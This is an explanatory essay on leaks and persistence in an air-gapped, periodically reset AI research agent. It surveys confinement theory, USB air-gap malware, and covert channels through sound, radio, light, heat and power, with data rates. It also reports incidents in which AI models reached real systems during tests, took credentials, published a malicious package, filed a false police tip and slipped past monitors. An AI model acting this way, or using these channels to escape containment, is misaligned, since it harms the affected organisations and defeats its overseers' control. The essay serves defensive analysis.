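# Whether an air-gapped AI research agent that is reset periodically can still leak or retain information

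## The arrangement and the two questions it raises

An air-gapped AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop on a machine with no wired or wireless link to any outside network. The model acts through tools such as a command shell, files and code, so it can analyse data, write and run programs, and revise its work without a person at every step. The machine is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits what the agent can do. Some operators would add a periodic reset, which returns the machine to a fixed starting state. An operator might want both measures because the data is confidential, nobody fully trusts the model, or both. People still have to carry the results out by hand, and anything they deliberately carry out is called an export.

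Two questions follow. What information can get out besides the intended results? And what can survive the reset?

### A running example

Suppose a company has finished a drug trial with 5,000 patients. It wants the records analysed without anyone outside learning whether the drug worked before it announces the result. Staff load the records and a copy of the model onto a machine in a locked room. The agent starts at six on Monday evening and works for 24 hours. On Tuesday evening a technician copies a written report, the analysis code and a cleaned dataset without patients' names onto a removable drive. A colleague then checks the drive at the release point, which consists of a desk outside the room and the procedure followed there.

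Overnight the technician wipes the machine by cutting the power, overwriting the disk with a stored image, and loading a fresh copy of the model with an empty context (the text the model works from). A new run starts on Wednesday evening. The wipe returns main memory, the disk's contents and the agent's context to their starting state. It does not affect the firmware (software stored inside hardware components) or the drive that has already left the room.

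A leak is information that leaves the sandbox against policy. If a share trader learns on Tuesday that the drug failed, that is a leak, however the news got out. Persistence is information from before a reset that is still available to the agent afterward. A note that Monday's run wrote and Wednesday's run can read is persistence, even if it never left the room.

Either safeguard can work perfectly without solving the other problem. If the company keeps the air gap but stops wiping the agent, the agent can build up notes for months. With the wipe in place but a network connected, the agent can send out the trial result in the first minute, and the wipe will then destroy the local record of how it did so.

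An air gap also doesn't fully close the boundary in space, since a drive crosses it every cycle. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, treats an air gap as a schedule that removes the paths that are always open and keeps those that open only for a transfer. If a cycle has T equal time steps and the transfer takes one of them, an inspector who looks in at a random moment finds no open path with probability (T − 1)/T. For the drug company, one hour of copying in a 48-hour cycle makes that 47/48, or about 98%. The inspector would then correctly report that the machine has no connection, but would have learned nothing about the drive. A useful inspection has to happen during the transfer. The company has the advantage of setting the timetable, so it can make transfers rarer.

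Takashita also counted paths through time, using a commercial coding agent in its hosted environment. Asked to list its tools, the agent found 143 and sorted their effects into ten kinds. Six kinds outlasted a reset of its context:

- saving work to a code repository
- changing an external service
- publishing
- sending a message
- scheduling a future session
- starting another agent

Takashita did not count network access among the six, and concludes that cutting the network would remove none of them. That conclusion is too strong for an air-gapped machine in a locked room, which cannot publish anything or change an external service. A full disk wipe would also remove a repository or a schedule kept on that disk. The inventory covers one agent in one session, and the agent did the sorting itself, using its tools' descriptions. It still shows that "reset" is ambiguous unless someone specifies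 which layers are cleared, because emptying the context leaves in place everything the agent saved elsewhere.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced both questions long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a program written by somebody else, called the service, and gives it the private data it needs to do its job. The customer wants assurance that the service will not pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can see bad output and complain, but a leak will generally leave no sign. Lampson asked for safeguards that would hold for any program, including one that tries to escape.

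Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are direct, such as the service writing the data to a file that its owner can open or sending a message to another of the owner's programs. Others use things that nobody built for communication. The owner has to receive a bill, for instance, and the service can encode data in the amount. The service can also vary its load on the machine, and another program running at the same time can observe the change in performance.

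Memory comes first on the list. A service with memory can collect data during one call and hand it over during a later one, so Lampson's starting rule is that a confined program "must be memoryless". The drug company is trying to enforce the same rule with its wipe. Lampson thought this was easy on most systems of the day and spent only a few sentences on it, using a procedure in the programming language ALGOL as his example. A whole machine, with disks and firmware, has much more to erase than a procedure does.

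The other rules deal with leaks from one place to another. Total isolation, under which the program calls no other program, would be enough to prevent them, but Lampson judged it impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. A weaker rule lets the confined program call others if the customer trusts them or confines them too. Information can still leak through the bill and the load on the machine, so Lampson proposed masking these channels. The customer decides what goes into the channel, and the operating system makes the program's behaviour conform, slowing it down if necessary. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list and the service could refuse the job, much as with an industrial purchase order. Where full enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its amount. Lampson estimated that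 a suitably restricted form of bill would carry only a few bits, or tens of bits.

Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, he said designers can close stored-data paths and legitimate outputs such as the bill with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert paths seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

The drug company's difficulty starts earlier, with the legitimate output, which is the agent's report. The report corresponds to the bill, but the company cannot work it out for itself, or it would not need the agent. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a customer in this position, who can tell that a bill looks plausible but cannot check it exactly. This customer can no longer use masking, but is still guaranteed that total leakage is at most the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages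 sent through it.

### Kinds of channel, and capacity

Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths not intended to carry information at all, and put stored files in a separate class. Later writers widened the term to cover both stored values and timing, and that broader meaning is now standard.

A covert channel is a path that was not meant for communication but that a sender deliberately uses to pass information, as when a prisoner taps on a heating pipe. A side channel reveals information without any sender intending it. For example, a passer-by who sees office windows lit at midnight can infer that a deadline is near. In a storage channel, one party changes a stored value that another later reads, as when a tenant turns a flowerpot on the windowsill and a friend sees it that afternoon. A timing channel conveys information through when something happens or how long it takes, so a phone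 that rings at noon rather than at one can convey a message even if nobody answers.

One piece of hardware can be both a side channel and a covert channel. A processor fan that speeds up during heavy calculation unintentionally reveals that the machine is busy. In *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, describes an AI that deliberately uses its control of the fan to send Morse code.

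Capacity is the most information a channel can carry reliably, in bits per second or bits per export. If the flowerpot has two positions and the tenant turns it at most once a day, it carries at most one bit a day. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely values carries log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight carries three. At one bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits over the agent's 24 hours, or 10,800 characters at eight bits each, which is about four pages of text. At one bit per export, with an export every two days, it carries roughly 180 bits a year, or 22 characters. Noise lowers these figures but rarely brings them to zero. Lampson pointed out that if the service has any effect on the system, however slight, a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though more slowly. Security standards have therefore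 set capacity thresholds instead of requiring zero capacity.

A low capacity does not guarantee a small loss. The drug company's most damaging secret may be a single bit: did the drug work? Schroeder de Witt builds an argument on cases like this. An ordinary program has no reason to leak that fact in preference to any other scrap of the records, while an agent that understands the records can pick it out. A limit on bits therefore limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

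- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle, without discussion, which fact the signal stands for.
- The capacity is below the information content of the most damaging fact.

Ordinary limits can meet the last condition when the harm would come from leaking the full records of 5,000 patients, but hardly when it would come from a single yes or no. Schroeder de Witt offers an argument without a new experiment, and acknowledges that researchers who measure information flow already weigh leaks by their value to an attacker. The conclusion still seems right for the drug company, because it can learn little from a count of leaked bits until it knows what information those bits could carry.

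### What a leak needs, and what persistence needs

A leak needs a receiver that can observe the signal. Lampson's example of the loaded machine works only because a second program runs alongside the first and can observe the machine's performance. The drug company's machine has no other user, so the agent could vary the load without leaking anything. If someone left a phone recording in the same room, the phone would be a receiver because it could pick up the fan noise. The arrangement itself includes several receivers: the technician, the colleague at the release point, and everyone who later opens the report or runs the code.

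Information persists across a reset only if it is stored somewhere the reset does not reach and the agent reads it again. A note on the disk does not meet the first condition, because the wipe overwrites it. Data left in a component's firmware might survive the wipe but would not meet the second condition if no later run reads it. Monday's analysis code meets both if staff load it back onto the machine on Wednesday as a starting point, because the copy on the drive was outside the room during the wipe and the agent begins its new task by reading it.

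Wednesday's run may be able to find something Monday's run left, even though it has no memory of where to look. Schroeder de Witt's argument relies on Schelling points, the choices that two parties would each make without communicating because both find them obvious. Two runs of the same model share all their training, so the second could well look where the first would have thought to write. The argument doesn't establish how often this would happen in practice, so that would have to be measured.

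### Confined and resettable AI in 2012

The idea of locking up an AI and using only its outputs goes back at least to Eric Drexler in 1986. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed keeping AI systems inside simulated worlds until people understood how they behave. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) applied Lampson's problem to AI and proposed a protocol for confining it more securely.

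That protocol includes a reset. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), operators start at the strictest of several levels of communication. Once the system has proved safe there for a set time, they return it to its initial state and move to the next, looser level. This probably prevents the system from carrying plans or observations from one level into the next. However, because the reset comes between levels, the system could answer many questions within one level before operators reset it.

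Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed erasing the system after every answer. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) asked whether an oracle that can only say yes or no, and that loses its memory after each answer, could still secretly send out a dangerous message. He concluded that it might in principle. It remained unclear whether it could in practice, which depended on how well the oracle could hide that some of its answers were dishonest.

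The press had already covered the idea of combining an air gap with a reset by March 2012. A news report that Hot Air reposted under the title *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* suggested using a computer without internet access and, if all else failed, regularly pressing the "reset" button. Few of the researchers expected such measures to last. Yampolskiy thought secure long-term confinement unlikely and hoped for a little more time to find a permanent solution. Chalmers, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless for the drug company, which would have no use for a machine that produced no output. Later work treated confinement as a tool for studying AI safely. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote guidelines for sandbox software meant to protect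 researchers against leaks, manipulation of staff and cyberattacks from within.

These proposals only partly apply to a working research agent. The drug company can reset its machine much as Ord would reset an oracle, but it cannot restrict the agent to yes-or-no answers. The technician carries the report, the code and a dataset out of the room, and even a modest dataset of ten megabytes holds 80 million bits.

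## How air gaps have failed in practice

For years, spies have crossed air gaps using removable drives like the one the technician carries out of the room. In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET analysed 17 espionage frameworks, which are sets of malicious programs that work together against air-gapped networks. The frameworks spanned 15 years, and four of them became known in 2020. All 17 used USB drives and attacked only Windows computers, SecurityWeek reported.

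ESET's *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) covers only malware that gives an attacker a hidden, offline way to communicate with an air-gapped system. It calls such malware a framework and divides frameworks into connected and offline ones. In a connected framework, the attacker first takes over an ordinary office computer that is on the internet. Malware there copies itself to a USB drive that an employee plugs in. The employee carries the drive to the isolated machine, where the malware runs, gathers files and hides them on the drive. When the drive is plugged into the office computer again, the malware there sends the files to the attacker. The employee need not know this is happening. An offline framework has no such office computer, so the attacker needs someone on site to handle the drive.

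The pattern is dangerous for the drug company if the technician uses the same drive every cycle and a colleague opens it on an office computer between cycles. Malware on the drive could then survive every wipe of the air-gapped machine.

### From Stuxnet to GoldenJackal

In the best-known case, operatives plugged a USB device carrying the Stuxnet worm into a Windows computer, and the infection eventually destroyed numerous centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, according to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*. Many believe that US and Israeli teams led the attack. Sabotage like this depends mainly on getting code into the isolated system, while spying also requires getting data out.

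Agent.btz, a worm used for spying, reached US military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the breach started with an infected flash drive in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He wrote that the code spread to both classified and unclassified systems and could have moved data from them to servers under foreign control.

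A more secure USB drive can still be used to attack an air-gapped system. *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes how the group targeted one type of secure USB drive. A South Korean defence company had built the drive with features meant to meet the country's security guidelines. Tick spies mainly on organisations in Japan and South Korea. Unit 42 called the technique uncommon.

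Attackers were still using USB drives to get past air gaps in the 2020s. In 2024 ESET reported on one such group, GoldenJackal, which had stolen sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. Dorais-Joncas, commenting for ESET, said that an air gap adds protection but does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or poor employee habits.

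### How much 17 out of 17 proves

ESET's count is some evidence that well-funded attackers preferred USB drives, though it does not show that drives are the only channel worth guarding. ESET's definition would have included malware that sent data out by sound or radio, as researchers have done in laboratory demonstrations, but the review contained none.

But suppose the 17 were a random sample of all frameworks, and that a share p of all frameworks used a channel other than USB. The chance that all 17 would use USB is (1 − p)¹⁷, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 16%. Even a random sample of this size would therefore be compatible with one framework in seven using something else.

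The sample is also far from random, since it contains only malware that somebody found and made public. A framework that travels by USB leaves copies on drives, and often on an internet-connected computer where antivirus software can detect it. Malware that used another way out might leave fewer traces. The fact that all 17 frameworks used USB drives therefore doesn't show that other routes are safe, just as the fact that all 17 targeted Windows doesn't show that a Linux machine is safe. The review also gives no failure rate for air gaps, because nobody knows how many isolated networks attackers have tried to enter, or how many they entered undetected.

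The result also may not apply to an AI agent because the attackers ESET studied started outside and first had to get their code onto the isolated machine. A USB drive can carry code in and data out, but sound and radio offer no easy way to install software on a machine that is not already set up to receive it. The drug company's agent starts inside, with access to the records and a command shell, and needs only a way to send data out. The attackers' choice of channel is therefore a poor guide to the agent's. However, the attackers had arranged for a receiver, which an agent acting alone may lack.

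The record does justify putting the drive first on the company's list. It cannot justify leaving the other channels off.

### Tests that were online by mistake

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed incidents that involved no outside attacker. It had begun reviewing its cybersecurity tests a week earlier, after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They grouped these into three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

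All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to an outside testing partner called Irregular, had a live connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection at the time.

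Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and entered a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic rated this the most serious impact. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

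Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. The chance that an agent will misuse an open connection could be much higher, because it should be calculated only from the runs that had a connection, and there may have been far fewer of those. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately switched internet access on, and Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those actions also affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models were asked to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so neither figure applies directly to an agent that analyses drug trials.

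The breaches went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July. It contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. The July review was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found another set of runs that had had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone undiscovered for about seven months. In September, Anthropic reported a total of four incidents in seven runs.

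Anthropic then widened its search, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the drug company's 24-hour run falls within that range. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about the thirtieth of its 1,881 actions. If the company's machine had a connection that nobody knew about, a wipe on Tuesday evening would probably come far too late to stop the agent from using it.

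### The October disclosures

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October after further review of its models' actions, describes cases from evaluations and the company's everyday use of Claude. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data for which a site required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

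Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police false information through a tip form about an unsolved homicide. It had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, so this case is closer to ordinary office work than the capture-the-flag runs are.

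Anthropic responded by halting live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for a Ukrainian news site, reported that access would stay off until the company was confident it could monitor and control its agents. The UK institute has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. Both organizations had relied on the models to stay within bounds while connected.

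### Defeated gaps and missing gaps

GoldenJackal crossed its victims' air gaps, whereas the organisations that ran the Irregular tests mistakenly believed they had isolation. Anthropic wrote that its models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything", because they already had a way out. OpenAI's models, however, had to exploit a previously unknown software flaw to get out.

The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. An operator can prevent a gap from being defeated only by strengthening the boundary, for instance by controlling which drives cross it. That would not have helped in the Irregular tests, because the connection ran through an opening that the operators had not noticed. A check for such openings would have helped. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

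Even then, the Irregular environments would not strictly have been air gaps. The drug company's model runs on the isolated machine itself, whereas a typical sandbox contacts a model that runs elsewhere. Anthropic's recommended setup permits one outside connection for this purpose, so isolation depends on software settings that block everything else. A mistake in those settings can leave no visible sign. The company's equivalent mistake would be a cable left plugged in or a wireless card left installed, which someone in the room might notice.

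### Checking that the gap is there

A network diagram or configuration file shows how somebody intended to isolate a system. To verify the isolation, an operator needs evidence that would be different if the isolation had failed. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before the evaluation, they should have the model analyse the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision, with the internet disconnected and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

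An operator can test for an ordinary network link from both sides. A technician uses the machine to try to contact an outside computer that the operator controls, while a colleague records any traffic leaving the machine, using equipment that the machine cannot alter. The recording is needed because a failed contact attempt shows only that one route was closed. They should also run the test once with a link deliberately connected, to check that the test can detect one. For an air-gapped machine, they would also physically inspect the cables and wireless hardware.

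All of this has to be repeated after any change to the equipment, and a clean result does not rule out a cable that somebody plugs in later. Takashita's point about inspecting at the right moment also applies, because a test while the machine is idle will miss a path that opens only for a transfer. Anthropic therefore also recommends monitoring network activity continuously during each run, with the power to end the run. After July, it built a classifier, an automated detector that blocks an action when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access.

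The agent's own account is no substitute for these checks, because an agent asked whether its sandbox is sealed could give a confident wrong answer. In July Anthropic accepted that its models had mistaken the internet for part of the simulation, but by September it thought their reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions. The internal research model tested at length whether its internet was real and wrongly decided that it was in a full replica.

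A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can fail in the same way, whereas a network traffic log does not depend on what the agent believes. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Instructions give some protection, but they work less well as the agent takes more turns after reading them. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic now tells its partners to write "You should not access the internet" in their prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the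 isolation fails and the agent can reach the internet, which would make the old wording false.

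## Sound, radio, light, heat and power

A computer with no network links still makes noise, gives off heat, blinks its lights and draws a varying current. Software running on it can influence all of these, so the computer can leak information even when tests find no network connection.

### How software changes what a machine gives off

A processor's power consumption is roughly P ≈ αCfV², where α is the share of the circuit that is active, C is its capacitance, f is its operating frequency and V is its voltage. Heavy calculation raises some of these values. The extra power turns into heat, which makes the fans run faster. *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) reports that running a desktop PC at full load raised temperature readings in the processor's cores by about 20°C almost at once, and those on the motherboard by 10°C over half an hour. Rapidly changing currents also make wires give off radio waves.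 A disk light flickers when a program reads files, and a screen draws more power for white pixels than for dark ones.

A sender can therefore signal without a transmitter by computing at some moments and pausing at others, in a pattern that a receiver can recognise. The drug company's agent could do this because its job includes starting and stopping calculations.

In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) separate methods that vary the computing load from those that operate a peripheral, such as a speaker. This distinction matters for defence because the company can remove a speaker but not the processor.

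Most of this research assumes that an attacker has put malware on the isolated machine and arranged for a receiver nearby. The agent would still need the receiver even though it doesn't need malware.

### Sound

Computer speakers can play tones too high for most people to hear, and nearby microphones can record them. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2013 Hanspach used such tones to link air-gapped laptops 19 metres apart at 20 bits per second. A later method, MOSQUITO, used speakers or headphones as microphones, so neither computer needed a real microphone. Choi and colleagues give its rate as 10 to 166 bits per second, and *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) gives its maximum range as 8 metres.

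The receiver can also be a smartwatch. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) sent data by ultrasound to an infected watch more than 6 metres away at up to 50 bits per second. Keyboard typing barely disturbed the signal, but the wearer's body could block much of it.

The error rates behind those figures are erratic. With a laptop as the sender, the watch made no errors at 5 bits per second at any distance from one to nine metres. At 50 bits per second it got 12.5% of the bits wrong at six metres and all of them wrong at eight, but made no errors at nine. Apart from the total failures, every published error rate is zero or a small multiple of 1/24, which suggests that each was measured on only about two dozen bits. If so, a true error rate of up to about 12% could still produce a result of zero errors.

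Some secure sites remove all audio hardware to create what is called an audio gap. Guri (2024), in *PIXHELL Attack*, got around this by using the screen to produce sound. The coils and capacitors inside an LCD monitor vibrate slightly as the image changes, and in tests a phone or laptop 2 metres away received data from the noise at 5 to 20 bits per second. The image is visible to anyone looking at the screen, and darkening it to avoid notice also weakens the sound. Guri and his co-authors have also sent data through the noise of fans, hard disks and power supplies, so removing the speakers limits acoustic leaks but does not rule them out.

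### Radio waves and magnetic fields

Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson showed in 1998 that software could control the radio emissions of a display cable. More recent work has used other parts of the computer, such as the circuits that connect the processor to its memory (*RAMBO*, Guri 2024). In Guri's tests, three desktop PCs sent 1,000 bits per second over 3 metres with 2% to 4% errors, and 100 bits per second over 7 metres without errors. At 5,000 bits per second and above, the error rate was mostly over 5%.

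Running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, would not stop this. The signal from a virtual machine still had an error rate below 1%, although Guri notes that heavy work elsewhere on the same computer might interrupt it.

In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a video cable emit radio signals that ordinary commercial LoRa equipment could decode. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio technology for devices such as environmental sensors and pet trackers. The signal reached receivers up to 87.5 metres away, or carried up to 21.6 kilobits per second, but not both at once. This could work while the monitor was dark.

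This result matters more than the faster ones for an agent acting alone, because many buildings already have LoRa receivers that forward the signals they pick up to the internet, so nobody has to smuggle one in. Somebody would still have to collect the messages at the other end.

Across the radio experiments, data rates fall steeply with distance. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of earlier methods, BitJabber reaches 100 to 300 kilobits per second, but only within 3 metres and with a software-defined radio, a receiver that can tune to almost any signal. EMLoRa works at up to 137 metres, but at no more than 14 bits per second.

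A busy processor also produces a weak, slowly changing magnetic field. A method called MAGNETO reads this field with the magnetic sensor in a nearby smartphone, at up to 5 bits per second according to Choi and colleagues.

### Light

Researchers have sent up to 4,000 bits per second from a hard drive's activity light, 10 to 1,000 from the lights on routers and switches, and about 20 from the infrared lamps of security cameras, according to a comparison in *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (Noever, 2026). Light can also leak data that no one is trying to send, which is called a side channel. In 2002 Loughry and Umphress found that the status lights on some network equipment revealed the data being processed.

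Noever's own experiment used a smart bulb and a camera placed in or beside the lampshade. The reported rates were 0.24 bits per second using tiny changes of colour and 0.44 using brightness. In the colour test, the two-letter message "hi" (16 bits) took about 160 seconds to get through, so the useful rate was nearer 0.1 bits per second. A 17-character message failed, and so did an eight-character one, apparently because a nearby computer screen switched off halfway through.

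The bulb took its commands over a local network, so an air-gapped agent could not have controlled it. The agent could control the disk light on its own machine. Light is the easiest of these signals to stop, since opaque tape or a room without windows or cameras is enough.

### Heat

BitWhisper sends data between two infected office computers standing side by side. One runs a heavy workload and warms the other, whose built-in sensors detect the rise in temperature. With the cases almost touching, the first one-degree rise took three minutes. Beyond 40 centimetres, the second computer detected nothing. Guri reports an effective rate of 1 to 8 bits per hour.

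Air circulation makes a large difference. When the two computers stood on a table in the middle of a room, with no wall to trap the warm air, the first degree of warming took about 25 minutes. Half a metre of empty space would protect the drug company's machine. *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of how attackers could steal the keys to digital currency, treats heat as less relevant because it is so slow.

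### Mains current and USB power

PowerHammer reads the computer's changing workload with a current sensor clamped around a power line. Guri and colleagues received 1,000 bits per second without errors from the line feeding a desktop PC. With a server, they received 100 bits per second without errors, but 26% of the bits were wrong at 500 bits per second.

An attacker can place the sensor without entering the locked room, because the current also passes through the building's main electrical panel. There, the signal mixes with the current drawn by lights and other equipment. The desktop PC's error-free rate dropped to 3 bits per second, and about 4% of bits were wrong at the headline rate of 10 bits per second.

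SPECTER, published in October 2026, sends data by switching the power or operating state of USB devices. The charging status of a phone plugged into the isolated computer can reveal the data at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. A person or camera watching a mouse light go on and off can read 1 bit per second. An antenna also picked up the switching, but it had to touch the cable.

Choi and colleagues also report failures. The mouse gave a usable signal on a Windows laptop, but none of the five kinds of peripheral they tested did so on an Ubuntu desktop. They give no systematic error rates.

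### Published rates and distances

| Method and source | Medium | Reported rate | Distance | Receiver | Access the sender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper, Guri | Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | Up to 40 cm | Temperature sensors in an infected computer | Control of processor load |
| MAGNETO, Choi and colleagues | Magnetic field | Up to 5 bits/s | Nearby | Smartphone's magnetic sensor | Control of processor load |
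| MOSQUITO, Choi and colleagues; Staat and colleagues | Ultrasound | 10–166 bits/s | Up to 8 m | Speakers or headphones used as microphones | Control of audio output |
| PowerHammer, Guri and colleagues | Mains current | 1,000 bits/s; 10 bits/s | Computer's own power line; main electrical panel | Clamp-on current sensor | Control of processor load |
| RAMBO, Guri | Radio from memory circuits | 1,000 bits/s; 100 bits/s | 3 m; 7 m | Software-defined radio | Control of memory activity |
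| PIXHELL, Guri | Sound from a screen | 5–20 bits/s | 2 m | Phone or laptop microphone | Control of the screen image |
| SmartAttack, Guri | Ultrasound | Up to 50 bits/s | Over 6 m | Infected smartwatch | Control of a speaker |
| TEMPEST-LoRa, Sun and colleagues | Radio from a video cable | Up to 21.6 kbit/s | Up to 87.5 m, at a lower rate | Commercial LoRa receiver | Control of the screen image |
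| SPECTER, Choi and colleagues | USB power | 0.2–1 bit/s | Attached phone, or within sight | Phone, person or camera | Administrator rights |

SPECTER needs administrator rights, which is an obstacle if the company gives its agent an ordinary user account. These rights matter less for the methods based on workload, because any agent allowed to run demanding programs can change the processor's load. The company could hardly forbid such programs without ending the research.

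### How long a leak would take

The time needed to send N bits at R bits per second is N/R. Rates this different lead to very different risks:

| Information | 8 bits per hour | 1 bit/s | 1,000 bits/s | 300,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 7.5 minutes | 1 second | 1 millisecond | Almost instant |
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 hours | About 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Under 1 millisecond |
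| Notes of 10.8 kilobytes | 450 days | 1 day | 86 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Model weights of 1 terabyte | 114 million years | 250,000 years | 250 years | 10 months |

At BitWhisper's slowest rate, one bit per hour, the 256-bit key would take 256 hours to send. The drug company's agent runs for 24 hours at a time, so the fastest heat channel would carry at most 192 bits before the wipe. Every other method in the earlier table could send the whole key within one run, if it worked as reported.

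Every channel is fast enough to reveal whether the drug worked, even if the sender repeats the answer many times to overcome noise. The 5,000 full patient records would take longer. At 1,000 characters each, they would total 40 million bits, which would take 11 hours to send at 1,000 bits per second and about 15 months at 1 bit per second.

These channels are mostly too slow to leak model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The exception is BitJabber, with a reported rate of 300 kilobits per second, which would transmit a terabyte in ten months and a 100-gigabyte model in about one month. But the receiver would have to stay within 3 metres the whole time, and anyone who can arrange that could probably carry out a drive instead.

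Reported rates also overstate how much information gets through when there are many errors. If a share p of the bits flips at random, each bit sent carries at most 1 − H(p) bits of usable information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For PowerHammer's server at 500 bits per second, p is 0.26, so the limit is about 87 usable bits per second. The same server delivered more usable information at 100 bits per second, where it had no errors.

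### Offices, laboratories and server halls

Most of these figures come from desktop PCs in offices or laboratories, with a receiver that the researchers had set up. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University wrote or co-wrote the papers on seven of the nine methods in the table. TEMPEST-LoRa and SPECTER come from groups at other institutions. They support the general claim that software can signal through a machine's emissions, but they do not confirm the rates reported for the other seven methods.

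There is less published evidence for the machines that usually run AI. The closest is PowerHammer's test of a single server. At higher frequencies, the server's signal was 15 decibels weaker than the desktop PC's, or about one-thirtieth of the power, and its error-free data rate was a tenth as high. Guri published a 2022 study of leaks through the noise of graphics processors' cooling fans, and BitWhisper lists the graphics processor among a PC's main sources of heat.

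These experiments don't give a reliable rate for a hall full of busy machines. Hundreds of fans and power supplies would mask a weak signal, as PowerHammer's drop from 1,000 to 10 bits per second at the electrical panel suggests. But a rack of graphics processors draws far more current than an office PC, so a program that can start and stop them together would produce a stronger signal. Only measurements would show which effect is larger. The uncertainty is less reassuring for the drug company, because a single machine in a quiet locked room is much like the ones in the experiments.

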